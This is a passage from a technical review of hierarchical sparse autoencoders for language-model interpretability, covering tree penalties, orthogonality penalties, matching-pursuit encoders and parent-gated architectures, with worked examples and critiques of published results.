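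Anyone who wants a tree has to build it after training. For their standard SAEs on the children's stories, the researchers compared latents in neighbouring dictionary sizes, treating the latent from the smaller dictionary as a possible parent and the one from the larger as a possible child. They measured how closely the two latents' activations agreed on the tokens where the child was active, and linked the pair if the score passed 0.6. Some latents passed with several parents, but the published trees show only the best match for each, which makes the structure look more like a tree than it was.

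## Penalties on groups of latents and on the angles between them

A Matryoshka loss gives each latent a level but no parent. A penalty can describe the whole tree, and statisticians had such penalties well before anyone trained SAEs on language models. Penalties are also easy to try, because they add a term to the loss without changing the architecture of the encoder or decoder. The term can act on the activations of groups of latents or on the angles between decoder directions.

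### The group lasso and the tree penalty

Sparse coding, an older relative of the SAE, has no encoder. For each input x, an algorithm searches directly for the coefficients α that minimise

½‖x − Dα‖² + λ Ω(α)

where the columns of D are the dictionary's directions. If Ω is the sum of the absolute coefficients, this is the L1 penalty. The group lasso instead divides the coefficients into separate groups and adds up the groups' lengths, where a length is the square root of the sum of squares. Once one member of a group is active at 1, activating another at 0.1 raises the length only from 1 to 1.005, while the L1 penalty would rise to 1.1. Members of a group therefore tend to switch on and off together.

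Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010), in *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, used nested groups, following an earlier proposal by Zhao and colleagues. Each node of a tree has a group that contains the node and all its descendants. For a dog node with two children, corgi and greyhound, the penalty with equal weights is

Ω(α) = |α_corgi| + |α_greyhound| + √(α_dog² + α_corgi² + α_greyhound²)

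The only group that contains dog also contains both children, so the penalty can switch dog off only by switching off all three.

If the directions are orthogonal, one pass from the leaves to the root gives the exact solution. The starting values are the inner products of x with each direction. The algorithm first moves each child's value towards zero by λ, stopping at zero. It then computes the length ℓ of all three values and multiplies them by 1 − λ/ℓ, or sets them to zero if ℓ is no more than λ. With λ = 1, the results are:

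| Starting values (dog, corgi, greyhound) | L1 penalty | Tree penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 0.5 | 2, 1, 0 | 2.05, 0.68, 0 |
| 0.5, 1.6, 0.5 | 0, 0.6, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.5, 3, 0.5 | 0, 2, 0 | 0.26, 1.03, 0 |

In the last two rows, the L1 penalty leaves corgi active without dog. The tree penalty either removes corgi too or, when the evidence for corgi is strong, keeps dog active. The rule fails when dog starts at exactly zero, because dog then stays at zero even if corgi stays active. The rule also sets no minimum value for an active parent, so a value of 0.001 satisfies it.

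Jenatton and colleagues proved that a single pass works for any tree and takes about as much computation as an L1 penalty. They used it to learn dictionaries for image patches and hierarchies of topics from text. But the designer has to fix the tree's shape in advance, so training determines only what each node represents. A child with two parents also breaks the nesting, and *Learning Hierarchical and Topographic Dictionaries with Structured Sparsity* (2011) notes that the computation is harder for overlapping groups that do not form a tree.

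In the earlier example, with parent direction a and child-specific direction b, absorption lowered an SAE's average L1 penalty from 0.70 to 0.58. The tree penalty would reverse this incentive if the two latents formed a tree. The average would be 0.78 for separate latents and 0.87 for absorption, or 0.88 with the absorbing latent at the root. But a large dictionary would have many trees, and the absorbing latent could become the root of another one, which would bring the average back down to 0.58.

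The firing rule would also be weaker in an SAE. A ReLU encoder often outputs exact zeros, so the exception to the rule would be common, and the penalty would only encourage a parent to fire with its child.

### Different penalties for different groups

Li and Ren, in *Unlocking Hierarchical Concept Discovery in Language Models Through Geometric Regularization*, a 2025 workshop paper, use a simpler kind of grouping. Their exponentially weighted group SAE (EWG-SAE) divides the latents into five groups, and group k has the sparsity penalty

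λ_k = λ_base × 0.5^k

Each group's penalty is half the previous one's, so the heaviest penalty is 16 times the lightest. The paper argues that a uniform penalty encourages specific features to absorb broad ones.

In the worked example, unequal penalties should help only if the parent latent's L1 coefficient, λ_p, is less than about 0.41 times the child latent's, λ_c. On the input a + b, separate latents incur a total penalty of λ_p + λ_c, while an absorbing latent in the child's group incurs √2 λ_c. One step between groups gives a ratio λ_p/λ_c of 0.5, which is slightly too high, but two steps give 0.25. The parent also has to be in the more lightly penalised group, and nothing in the penalty prevents the SAE from putting the absorbing latent there too.

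Li and Ren report less absorption, with reconstruction and sparse probing scores that match the best existing SAEs. They also found negative correlations between groups, which they take to confirm a hierarchical organisation. This inference is doubtful if the correlations are between activations, because a parent and child should be positively correlated. In the worked example, the correlation between the two latents is +0.5 when they are separate and about −0.33 under absorption. Negative correlations are therefore closer to what one would expect from absorption, which the method is meant to fix.

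### Penalising similar decoder directions

OrtSAE, short for orthogonal SAE, penalises decoder directions for being similar. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, reason that both absorption and composition produce overlapping directions. They therefore add a term to the BatchTopK loss:

γ × average over latents i of (max over j ≠ i of cos(v_i, v_j))²

Each latent is penalised only for its similarity to its closest neighbour. Comparing all pairs among 65,536 latents would take about 4.3 billion cosines, so at each step the program randomly divides the latents into eight chunks of 8,192 and searches for neighbours only within each chunk, which cuts the work to an eighth. Any two latents share a chunk in about one step out of eight, so similar pairs are still penalised regularly. If the chunk size is fixed, the number of cosines grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

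To save time, the researchers also tried computing the penalty on every fifth step with γ five times as large, and the results were about as good. Training then took 361 minutes with eight chunks and 340 with 64, compared with 325 for BatchTopK and 373 for a Matryoshka SAE. This saves little time over Matryoshka here, although the paper elsewhere gives Matryoshka's overhead as 50%. If the extra 36 minutes over BatchTopK with eight chunks came entirely from the penalty, computing it on every step would add about 180 minutes, or 55%.

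The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. At an L0 of 70, Korznikov and colleagues report 65% less absorption than BatchTopK and 15% less composition, measured by how much of the decoder's variance a meta-SAE can explain. The size of the first reduction is uncertain. A drop of 0.17 that amounts to 65% implies an absorption rate of about 0.09, but their comparison of chunk numbers gives rates of 0.15 to 0.20 at the same L0. They also trained SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and of Llama-3-8B, again at an L0 of 70:

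| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | OrtSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma-2-2B** | | | |
| Absorption rate | 0.220 | 0.015 | 0.095 |
| Composition (meta-SAE) | 0.490 | 0.349 | 0.340 |
| Variance explained | 0.843 | 0.811 | 0.836 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.308 | 0.385 | 0.322 |
| **Llama-3-8B** | | | |
| Absorption rate | 0.148 | 0.022 | 0.070 |
| Composition (meta-SAE) | 0.461 | 0.323 | 0.316 |
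| Variance explained | 0.769 | 0.722 | 0.762 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.103 | 0.191 | 0.151 |

OrtSAE roughly halves absorption with almost no loss of reconstruction quality, but a Matryoshka SAE removes most of the absorption that remains. OrtSAE may miss this absorption because a penalty on cosines can hardly distinguish it from the usual similarity between neighbouring latents. In the spelling example from Chanin and colleagues, the absorbing latent had a cosine of only 0.12 with the letter's probe direction. The average latent in the OrtSAE for layer 20 of Gemma has a cosine of 0.11 with its closest neighbour.

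The composition results need some caution because OrtSAE's penalty targets almost the same quantity that the composition measures use. Cao and colleagues and *C2R* (2026) use the closest-neighbour cosine of Bussmann and colleagues, and OrtSAE minimises nearly the square of that cosine. *C2R*, which instead regularises across inputs, still scores marginally better than OrtSAE. The meta-SAE measure is less closely tied to the penalty, but it also responds to any direction that latents share. Absorption and spurious correlation removal are more independent tests.

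Korznikov and colleagues also report that OrtSAE finds 9% more distinct features. They mean that 9% of its latents have a cosine below 0.2 with every BatchTopK latent, whereas only 1.5% of BatchTopK latents have a cosine below 0.2 with every OrtSAE latent. But random directions would easily pass this test, because in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's activations, a random direction has a cosine of only about 0.09 with the closest of 65,536 others. Some of the 9% may therefore be new features and some may be noise. GPT-4o-mini found a random sample of OrtSAE latents as easy to interpret as those of the other SAEs, which is mildly reassuring.

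Some cases look more like a recovered hierarchy. A BatchTopK latent that fired only on the word "Queen" was close to a sum of two OrtSAE latents, one for "Queen" and one for titles and royalty. A latent for "jaw" broke down into latents for "jaw", for the mouth and for the token "aw". The researchers chose these examples from latents that OrtSAE directions could reconstruct with a cosine above 0.95, so we can't infer from them how often such breakdowns occur.

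### Does orthogonality suit a hierarchy?

The penalty is compatible with the geometry of parent and child features if each child latent represents only what distinguishes the child from its parent. In the theory of Park and colleagues, "corgi given dog" is orthogonal to "dog", so these two latents incur no penalty. If the SAE has no dog latent, the breeds' directions overlap, and the penalty favors a separate latent for "dog".

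Siblings are a harder case, because nothing in the theory makes their child-specific parts orthogonal to each other. OrtSAE does not penalise siblings that point in opposite directions, because its penalty uses the largest signed cosine. Park and colleagues find that categories such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish form the corners of a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle. If the simplex is regular and its centre represents the parent, the four child-specific directions have cosines of −1/3 with one another, so OrtSAE does not penalise them. The penalty in *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) would penalise them, because it adds up the squares of all the pairwise products, whatever their sign.

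Real siblings are rarely so evenly spaced. Corgis and dachshunds are both small, short-legged dogs, so their own parts may have a positive cosine even after the SAE has removed "dog". The penalty would then push the two latents apart. The SAE might learn a latent for "short-legged", which would be an improvement, or it might tilt both directions away from the true ones. The penalty weights every latent equally, but a latent that rarely fires has little effect on the reconstruction error, so the distortion should be worst for rare latents, including many of the specific children that a hierarchy is meant to organise.

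Levinson similarly criticizes OrtSAE for treating all pairs of decoder directions alike. Muchane and colleagues apply their penalty only to the general latents at the top of their architecture, and require the encoder direction of one latent to be orthogonal to the decoder direction of any other. They wanted to prevent duplicates, such as several latents for "dog", and found that the penalty also greatly reduced the number of latents that never fire. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) instead uses an encoding procedure that keeps interference low between levels but allows it within a level.

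*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) analyses which features can survive in an optimal flat code, and finds that a parent feature and its child are unstable at every angle unless their directions coincide. Absorption makes the pair stable by turning them into mutually exclusive features. An orthogonality penalty changes the objective, so it can work against absorption, but absorption still has the advantage of using fewer active latents.

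### Graph priors and ladder SAEs

A penalty can also encode which latents ought to be active together. A 2025 series of posts on LessWrong treats the SAE as a probabilistic model in which a prior describes how latents are expected to vary. A block prior expects correlations within categories, and a graph prior expects them between linked latents. Li, Panteleev and colleagues (2025), in *From Oragnized Shelves to Layered Catalogs*, reduce the graph prior to a simple penalty:

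sum over linked latents i and j of w_ij (f_i(x) − f_j(x))²

where w_ij is the strength of the link. This is symmetric, so it penalises a dog latent for firing without corgi just as much as the reverse. It can bring related latents together, but it doesn't express that one implies the other.

Li and colleagues tested the idea on crosscoders, SAE-like models that learn latents shared between layers. They trained the crosscoders on GPT-2's activations on TinyStories and built the graph from the similarity of sentence embeddings. The graph version reconstructed the activations about as well as an L1 version (0.935 compared with 0.940, where 1 is perfect). A version whose prior treated all latents as independent reached only 0.687.

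They conclude that the graph penalty preserves local neighbourhoods better, but the evidence is thin. The share of true neighbours among the closest 64 was 0.0134 for the graph version and 0.0129 for the L1 version. The L1 version did better with 256 neighbours and on a measure that accounts for their order. In the graph version 85% of the latents never fired, and in the L1 version 93% never did.

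The same post proposes "ladder" SAEs, which would break down one layer's activations at several scales, from fine to coarse. Each level would have its own sparse code and reconstruction loss, with a stronger sparsity penalty on the fine levels. A coarse latent should then reliably activate together with a small set of fine ones. Li and colleagues had no results for this design when they published.

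### Features that need more than one dimension

Groups are also useful when one feature occupies several dimensions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that Mistral 7B represents the days of the week as the corners of a heptagon and the months as the corners of a twelve-sided polygon. Each shape needs two dimensions, so a single direction cannot represent it.

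A flat SAE can represent a circle with as few as three latents, 120° apart, two of which are active at a time. But a point halfway between two of them requires an activation of 1 from each, for a total L1 penalty of 2, while a latent pointing straight at it would incur a penalty of only 1. The L1 penalty therefore favours adding more directions. With one active latent per input, covering the circle to within 10% error takes 32 latents. Halving the error roughly doubles the number of latents needed for a circle and quadruples it for a sphere.

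*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* proves a general version of this argument and presents it as a cause of feature splitting. The split latents have no missing parent in the usual sense, because each covers part of one continuous feature. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* calls this arrangement local tiling and contrasts it with a global solution, in which a compact group of latents spans the feature's whole shape.

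The group lasso favours the global solution. If two orthogonal latents form a group and their coefficients can be positive or negative, a point on a circle of radius 1 has a group length of 1 at every angle, while its L1 penalty varies between 1 and 1.41. The subspace-aware SAE (SASA) builds on this idea by giving each unit a block of decoder directions instead of one. It keeps only the most active blocks on each input and adds a penalty that discourages a block from using more dimensions than it needs. Under the paper's assumptions, the best solution represents a feature with a single block, provided the block has at least as many dimensions as the feature. The directions within the block can rotate freely, so they have no individual meaning.

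In a synthetic test with a circle, a sphere and a helix, five types of ordinary SAE spread each shape over tens to hundreds of latents, while SASA used one block. The paper also reports that SASA showed less splitting and absorption on GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, with about half the training tokens. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) applies three kinds of block-sparse model to images and finds that they describe activations in fewer bits than models based on single directions. The concepts they recover typically have two to four dimensions.

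A block can contain something like a hierarchy. In *Structuring Sparsity*, one block responds to faces, and the nose and eyes occupy different regions inside it, so an active block indicates a face and the position within it indicates which part. But researchers have to find and label these regions themselves. A two-dimensional block could also hold two unrelated directions, or two sibling concepts such as corgi and greyhound, so a good fit does not prove that the block represents a single two-dimensional feature.

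One way to check is to test whether positions between known points have meaning. The 2024 study of weekdays found some evidence that they do, because phrases such as "very late on Monday" moved Monday's activation towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) re-examines this interpretation, since an activation that appears to lie between two days may have moved around the circle, or the surrounding text may have shifted the positions of all the days. To separate these explanations, the study substitutes each of the seven days into 49,678 excerpts of web text that end in a weekday, leaving the preceding words unchanged.

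## Encoding features one after another

Nested losses and penalties change the training objective, but the encoder still scores every latent in a single pass. Costa and colleagues changed the encoder in *From Flat to Hierarchical*. Their Matching Pursuit SAE (MP-SAE) chooses one latent, subtracts its contribution from the activation, and chooses the next using only the remainder. If it chooses a general feature such as "dog" first, more specific features should be easier to detect in the remainder.

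### Scoring all latents at once

A standard encoder computes every latent's score from the same vector, so a score does not change when another latent has accounted for part of the input. This can lead the encoder to select the wrong latents when their directions overlap. Suppose a dictionary has a "dog" latent with direction (1, 0, 0), a latent for the corgi-specific part with direction (0, 1, 0), and a third latent with direction (0.8, 0, 0.6), which overlaps with "dog". The activation for a corgi is (2, 1, 0). If the encoder uses the decoder directions as its weights, the three scores are 2, 1 and 1.6. A TopK SAE with K = 2 then selects "dog" and the third latent, and misses the corgi part. If the SAE instead subtracts "dog" after selecting it, the remainder is (0, 1, 0), so the third latent scores 0 and the corgi latent scores 1.

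Most SAEs have separate encoder weights, so they could learn to avoid this particular mistake. But a single set of weights can't cancel every overlap in a large dictionary. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Beyond SAEs*, using synthetic data with 3,072 known features in 768 dimensions. They trained a TopK SAE, froze its decoder and then optimised the latent activations separately for each input. The variance explained rose from 81% to 92%, and the correlation between the latents' activations and the true ones rose from 0.86 to 0.95. With about 9,000 features, the same procedure barely helped because the SAE had mostly learned the wrong directions.

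*Shaped SAEs* (2026) describes a design that uses a similar matching rule but scores every latent against one fixed vector and subtracts nothing between selections. It takes no more compute than a TopK SAE, whereas matching pursuit has to rescore the whole dictionary at every step.

### The algorithm

Matching pursuit is a 1993 algorithm by Mallat and Zhang. The MP-SAE encodes with its decoder directions v_i, which ideally have length 1, instead of separate encoder weights. It starts with all latents at zero and the remainder r equal to the activation x (minus a bias in some versions). It then repeats three steps.

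1. Compute the score v_i · r for every latent, and choose the latent j with the highest score, s.
2. Add s to the activation of latent j.
3. Replace r with r − s v_j.

After T rounds, at most T latents are active, and r is the reconstruction error. Training adjusts the directions to make the final r as short as possible. Some versions stop early, once r is short enough or the algorithm starts choosing the same latents again.

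Subtraction makes the remainder orthogonal to the latent just chosen, because v_j · (r − s v_j) = s − s = 0. After the algorithm subtracts "dog", for example, the remainder has no component along "dog", so the next latent has to account for something else. Costa and colleagues connect this to conditional orthogonality, the property from Park and colleagues' geometry, and extend that property to any two latents on different levels of a hierarchy.

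This guarantee covers only the most recent choice, because subtracting a later latent can bring back some of an earlier one. A variant, orthogonal matching pursuit, prevents this by refitting all the chosen latents together. Costa and colleagues report that remainders usually stay nearly orthogonal to earlier choices even without this refitting. More importantly, the guarantee applies only to the remainder, not to the directions in the dictionary. The next latent only has to match the remainder better than the others do, so its direction may still overlap heavily with the parent's.

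The guarantee also requires directions of length 1. *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (Chanin, 2025) found that the lengths fell below 1 in some SAEs when the code did not enforce this. A direction of length 0.9 would leave 19% of its score in the remainder.

The sequential procedure makes the encoder more flexible. Each remainder depends on which latents the algorithm has already selected, so a latent's activation is no longer a fixed weighted sum of the input's coordinates. Costa and colleagues argue that the MP-SAE can therefore find features that no single linear map could detect.

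### When the compound goes first

Matching pursuit doesn't account for how general a latent is. Let a = (1, 0) be a parent latent and c = (0.8, 0.6) a compound latent that contains the parent and a child-specific part. The input (2, 1) contains two units of the parent's direction and one unit of the child-specific direction.

| Round | Remainder at the start | Score of a | Score of c | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
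| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 2.2 | c |
| 2 | (0.24, −0.32) | 0.24 | 0 | a |
| 3 | (0, −0.32) | 0 | −0.19 | none |

The encoder picks the compound latent c first, so the parent latent a fires at only 0.24 even though the input contains 2 units of its direction. Latent c supplies the other 1.76 units, which would give this input a SAEBench absorption score of 0.88. The best code for the two latents would be 0.67 for a and 1.67 for c, which would reconstruct the input exactly. The greedy choice of 2.2 for c is too large, and no later round can correct it unless negative activations are allowed.

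In general, the first latent chosen is the one with the smallest angle to the input. Here c is 37° from a, so c is chosen first whenever the input is more than about 18° from a in the direction of c. This happens when the child-specific part is more than a third as strong as the parent. If the dictionary had b = (0, 1) instead of c, the parent would be chosen first with a score of 2, and b would be second with a score of 1. So whether the order runs from general to specific depends on which latents training produces.

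### Which latents training favours

In the earlier absorption example, 30% of inputs are a alone and 20% are a + b. One dictionary has latents for a and b, and the other has latents for a and the compound (a + b)/√2. With two rounds, both dictionaries reconstruct every input. With one round, the first dictionary misses b whenever b is present, which gives an average squared error of 0.2, while the second still makes no error. A tight limit on the number of rounds therefore rewards absorption, just as a small K does in a TopK SAE.

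Absorption may even be easier for an MP-SAE to learn. A standard SAE has to learn encoder weights such as a − b to keep the parent latent inactive on a + b. An MP-SAE doesn't need such weights, because subtracting the compound leaves nothing for the parent latent to match.

Separate latents do better when the limit is loose and the strengths of parent and child vary independently. Suppose both strengths average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25. On inputs that contain both features, the average squared error after one round is about 0.06 with the compound dictionary and about 1.9 with separate latents. After two rounds, it is still about 0.05 with the compound dictionary but zero with separate latents. Which dictionary does better therefore depends largely on whether the algorithm has enough rounds for the features that are present.

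### A tree with similar siblings

Costa and colleagues tested the MP-SAE on artificial data adapted from the 20-feature toy tree of Bussmann and colleagues. Eleven of the features were top-level, and three of these had three children each. Siblings never occurred together. The feature strengths had the same mean and standard deviation as in the example above, and inputs contained 1.36 features on average.

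The researchers introduced controlled similarity between siblings by starting from orthogonal directions and mixing each one with those of its siblings, which produced correlations from 0 to 0.9 within a level. They then measured two errors. The within-level error compares the similarities between learned latents on the same level with the true similarities. The across-level error measures similarity between levels that should be orthogonal.

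| SAE | Within-level structure | Across-level structure |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, BatchTopK | Partly kept | Lost through absorption |
| Matryoshka | Lost | Mostly kept, though some runs failed |
| MP-SAE, correlation 0 or 0.3 | Recovered | Recovered |
| MP-SAE, correlation 0.6 | Partly recovered | Mostly kept |
| MP-SAE, correlation 0.9 | Lost | Degraded, but favoured over within-level structure |

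At correlations of 0 and 0.3, the MP-SAE recovered both the latents' directions and their activations. At 0.9, every SAE did badly, and the MP-SAE tended to use a single child latent for each parent instead of the three similar ones.

The Matryoshka SAE made a different error. Its latents for sibling features had negative similarities to each other, but the true features did not. Feature hedging could explain this. If the parent latent contains a little of every child, each child's latent has to subtract its siblings' parts to reconstruct the input correctly, so its direction would include a negative component of every sibling.

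The result shows that sequential encoding can recover a small hierarchy, but the comparison gave the MP-SAE an important advantage. The researchers trained the other SAEs to an average of 1.36 active latents, but let the MP-SAE continue until the remainder's length fell below 0.05 or the set of active latents stopped changing. The MP-SAE was therefore free of the sparsity pressure that causes absorption, and the varying strengths favoured separate latents. The data also had as many dimensions as features, so it required no superposition. When the latents are orthogonal, subtracting one doesn't change the scores of the others, and the greedy procedure is exact.

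### Images and captions

The experiments on real models mostly used images. Costa and colleagues trained SAEs on the last layer of CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer, with dictionaries 25 times as large as the activations. For the same number of active latents, the MP-SAE explained more of the variance in all four models.

Costa and colleagues also measured overlap with the Babel function, which gives the largest sum of absolute cosine similarities between any one latent and r others. The MP-SAE's latents overlapped more than those of standard SAEs over the whole dictionary, but less among latents active on the same input. They interpret the second result as a sign of conditional orthogonality. But the selection rule would produce low overlap with or without a hierarchy, because latents similar to one the algorithm has already subtracted get scores near zero. The result is therefore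 weak evidence that the features are nested.

In another experiment, researchers trained SAEs on the shared embeddings of images and captions in CLIP and three similar models, using about 100,000 images and 500,000 captions. For each latent, they computed the share of its average activation that came from images, after correcting for the larger number of captions. Standard SAEs mostly learned latents that responded almost entirely to either images or captions, with shares near 1 or 0. The MP-SAE learned many more latents with shares in between.

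Costa and colleagues suggest that the first rounds remove what is specific to images or to text, leaving shared concepts such as "zebra" in the remainder. This is plausible, but a score near 0.5 does not establish a shared concept, because a latent that fires on pictures of zebras and captions about trains would also get one. Shared latents would not amount to a hierarchy either, so the case for hierarchical features still rests mainly on the toy tree.

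### Adding latents after training

Another advantage of the MP-SAE is that researchers can change the number of active latents without retraining. Each round reduces the squared length of the remainder by s², provided the chosen direction has length 1, so additional rounds can improve the reconstruction but never worsen it. In the worked case, the squared length falls from 5 to 0.16 in the first round (5 − 2.2²) and to about 0.10 in the second.

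Experiments support this. On DINOv2, the MP-SAE's error kept falling as the researchers allowed more active latents. The error of TopK SAEs could rise once they used more active latents than in training, and ReLU SAEs stopped improving. The same happened on a four-layer language model trained on TinyStories, where all the SAEs had 100 active latents during training. The MP-SAE's error kept falling only after enough training, and at earlier checkpoints it levelled off as more latents were allowed.

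Nobody knows how many features a typical activation contains, so it is convenient that a researcher can choose a level of error and run the algorithm until it reaches that level. Lower error doesn't guarantee that the additional latents are meaningful, though, since late rounds may fit noise or correct earlier choices.

### Results on language models

Cao and colleagues included the MP-SAE in the comparison for their Tree SAE. They trained SAEs with about 24,000 latents on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, using 500 million tokens and L0 values from 32 to 80. For the MP-SAE, they capped the number of active latents and let it use fewer where possible. The MP-SAE had the best reconstruction, measured by variance explained and by how well it preserved the language model's predictions. But it did significantly worse than the TopK SAE on feature splitting and absorption. Its latents were also more similar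 to one another and harder to interpret, and their interpretability scores fell as L0 rose.

Chanin tested MP-SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 32,000 latents and L0 values of about 85 and 265. They reconstructed the activations better than BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at the same L0. But they did worse at sparse probing across more than 140 datasets, and had much higher absorption rates than even the BatchTopK SAEs. Chanin describes the post as not rigorous, but its results agree with those of Cao and colleagues, who used a different model.

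Encoding in rounds is also slow, because each round takes about as much computation as the whole encoding step of a standard SAE and the rounds have to run in sequence. Chanin reports that training took around 24 hours with a cap on the number of rounds and more than 100 without one, compared with about two for a standard SAE. A version that always ran 85 rounds trained more than three times as fast as the standard MP-SAE, with slightly better reconstruction.

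### Do the results conflict?

The two sets of results are partly the same findings described in different terms. Costa and colleagues found more overlap in the MP-SAE's dictionary, which they regard as harmless because similar latents rarely fire together. Cao and colleagues also found more similar latents, but count this as composition. Good reconstruction is also compatible with high absorption because, as Chanin points out, an encoder that is better at absorbing should have lower error at a given L0.

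The results on hierarchy are harder to reconcile. If a dictionary is conditionally orthogonal, a child latent adds nothing in its parent's direction and can't absorb the parent. A high absorption rate therefore suggests that the dictionaries trained on language models lack the property that the MP-SAE showed on the toy tree. But spelling features may be unusual, or the absorption metric may not suit a sequential encoder. Chanin considered the second possibility and couldn't think of a reason why that would be so. The metric is correct in at least the worked case, where the parent latent misses most of its feature.

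Larger synthetic data can help here because it has a known hierarchy and doesn't depend on spelling. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generated activations from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Of these, 10,880 belonged to 128 trees, in which a child could occur only with its parent, and siblings could not occur together. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and compared each latent with its closest true feature. The MP-SAE again had the best reconstruction, but its directions matched the true features poorly and its latents detected them poorly. Matryoshka SAEs had poor reconstruction but the best latents, with an average F1 score of up to about 0.88. This overall pattern held when the researchers varied the depth of the hierarchy.

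They also varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 to see how superposition affects each SAE. With fewer dimensions, the features interfere more, and the other SAEs explained less of the variance. The MP-SAE explained more of it as the dimensions decreased, even though its latents matched the true features less well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that it exploits accidental overlaps between features to reduce its error. A remainder contains parts of many features, and when those features share few dimensions, some latent will usually match the remainder fairly well, whether or not that latent's own feature is present.

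The most likely explanation is that the toy tree lacked the conditions that cause trouble in practice. It had no superposition and no tight limit on active latents, while language models probably have far more features than dimensions, and their SAEs have strict limits. *SynthSAEBench* does not separate all the possible causes, because its SAEs had only a quarter as many latents as there were features, which encourages hedging in every type of SAE. But the Matryoshka SAEs did much better under the same restriction.

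Flexible encoders don't necessarily overfit. Choi and colleagues' method also finds the activations separately for each input, but it optimises them jointly and penalises similar latents that fire together. It recovered the true features almost perfectly in all 16 of their synthetic settings. But the features in those settings occurred independently, so the experiments don't show whether the method would resist absorption.

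Costa and colleagues present the MP-SAE as a tool for studying hierarchical structure rather than a superior SAE, and warn that its bias may not suit flat or categorical features. Chanin suggests combining it with a Matryoshka loss, which would encourage general latents to form. The encoder would still compare every latent in every round, so a corgi latent could fire before the dog latent, or without it.

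## Latents that can fire only when their parent fires

In the H-SAE of Muchane and colleagues and the Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues, each specific latent has an assigned parent and can fire on an input only if that parent fires too, so a corgi latent cannot fire without the dog latent.

Because a child can fire only when its parent fires, activation coverage between them is always 1. The architecture guarantees this score, so it is not evidence that the two latents are related in meaning. Cao and colleagues therefore check separately whether both latents help to reconstruct the child's concept. The rule can, however, change which solutions have a low loss.

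### What the rule does to absorption

In the earlier absorption example, the parent latent of a flat SAE need not fire on the 20% of inputs that contain a + b, because the child latent supplies both directions by itself. If the child can fire only when its parent fires, neither latent fires on those inputs and the SAE misses the whole vector. The squared error on them is then 2, which raises the average error from 0 to 0.4. A Matryoshka loss also penalises the parent's failure to fire, but only in the prefixes that contain the parent without the child, whereas the firing rule makes that failure increase the error of the full reconstruction.

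The SAE can still get around the rule by making a + b a general latent, which needs no parent. This arrangement has an L0 of 0.5, compared with 0.7 for a parent and child. Both architectures reduce the incentive to do this by limiting general and specific latents separately. The hierarchical solution activates the same average of 0.5 general latents per input, so the compound doesn't reduce the number of active general latents, and it takes up an extra one.

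A parent could also satisfy the rule by firing at a strength of 0.001 while its child supplied almost all of the reconstruction. To prevent this, both methods score the reconstruction from the general latents alone, as Matryoshka SAEs do, so a parent that fires too weakly increases the loss.

### A small SAE inside each general latent

The H-SAE closely follows the geometric theory of Park and colleagues, in which "dog" has its own direction and the breeds form the corners of a shape in a low-dimensional subspace. Muchane and colleagues therefore give each latent of an ordinary TopK SAE its own small SAE, which works in a subspace of four or eight dimensions. They call these small SAEs experts, after the mixture-of-experts design, in which a network runs only a few of its parts on each input. In this report, "sublatents" are the latents of the experts.

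The H-SAE processes an activation x in four steps.

1. The top-level SAE encodes x and keeps the k largest activations.
2. For each active latent j, a matrix P_j compresses x to s numbers.
3. The small SAE of latent j encodes those s numbers and keeps only its most active sublatent.
4. A second matrix, Q_j, converts the result back to the original number of dimensions.

The reconstruction adds up the contributions of the active latents and their sublatents:

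x̂ = sum over active j of ( f_j(x) v_j + Q_j S_j(P_j x) )

where S_j is the small SAE of latent j. The first term is "dog" and the second is "corgi given dog".

In the two-dimensional example from the first section, dog = (1, 0), corgi = (1, 1) and greyhound = (1, −1). The dog latent has the direction (1, 0), P picks out the second coordinate, and the corgi and greyhound sublatents point in its positive and negative directions. On a corgi, the second coordinate is 1, so the corgi sublatent scores 1 and the greyhound sublatent scores −1. The encoder selects the corgi sublatent, and Q turns its output into (0, 1). Adding the dog latent's (1, 0) gives (1, 1).

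On an input that is simply a dog, (1, 0), both sublatents score 0. The encoder still selects one, since the rule always keeps the largest, but that sublatent adds nothing. Muchane and colleagues chose to keep a single sublatent because a more specific concept should sit at one corner of the shape. A dog, for example, is seldom both a corgi and a greyhound.

Trained H-SAEs seem to use near-zero values to express "none of these". In a small test with H-SAEs trained on Gemma's unembedding vectors instead of its activations, most sublatents were barely active. For the word "Queen", one H-SAE activated a general latent for "king" at 0.53, while the selected sublatent, for words such as "crown", was at about −0.001 (the activation function lets through small negative values). For "Chicago", however, a general latent for American states came with a clearly active sublatent for the Midwest.

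In the formula, each small SAE takes the original activation as input, rather than what remains after subtracting the parent's contribution, and the two matrices can take any values. A sublatent can therefore add some of the parent's own direction, which the theory's conditional orthogonality would rule out.

### The terms of the H-SAE's loss

With the coefficients that the researchers used, the loss is

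L = ‖x − x̂‖² + 0.1 ‖x − x̂_top‖² + 0.1 L_ortho + 0.001 L_sparse

where x̂_top is the reconstruction from the general latents alone. Without the second term, a general latent could become a mere switch for its sublatents, with no meaning of its own. Its weight is low because the top level has much less capacity than the whole H-SAE.

L_ortho is the orthogonality penalty on general latents described earlier, and L_sparse is an L1 penalty at both levels. Muchane and colleagues removed each penalty separately, and then both, in H-SAEs trained on the unembedding vectors. They found no obvious difference in the learned hierarchy, though they judged this by reading examples and report no scores. They kept L_ortho because it reduces the share of dead latents, which have stopped firing, to well under 1%.

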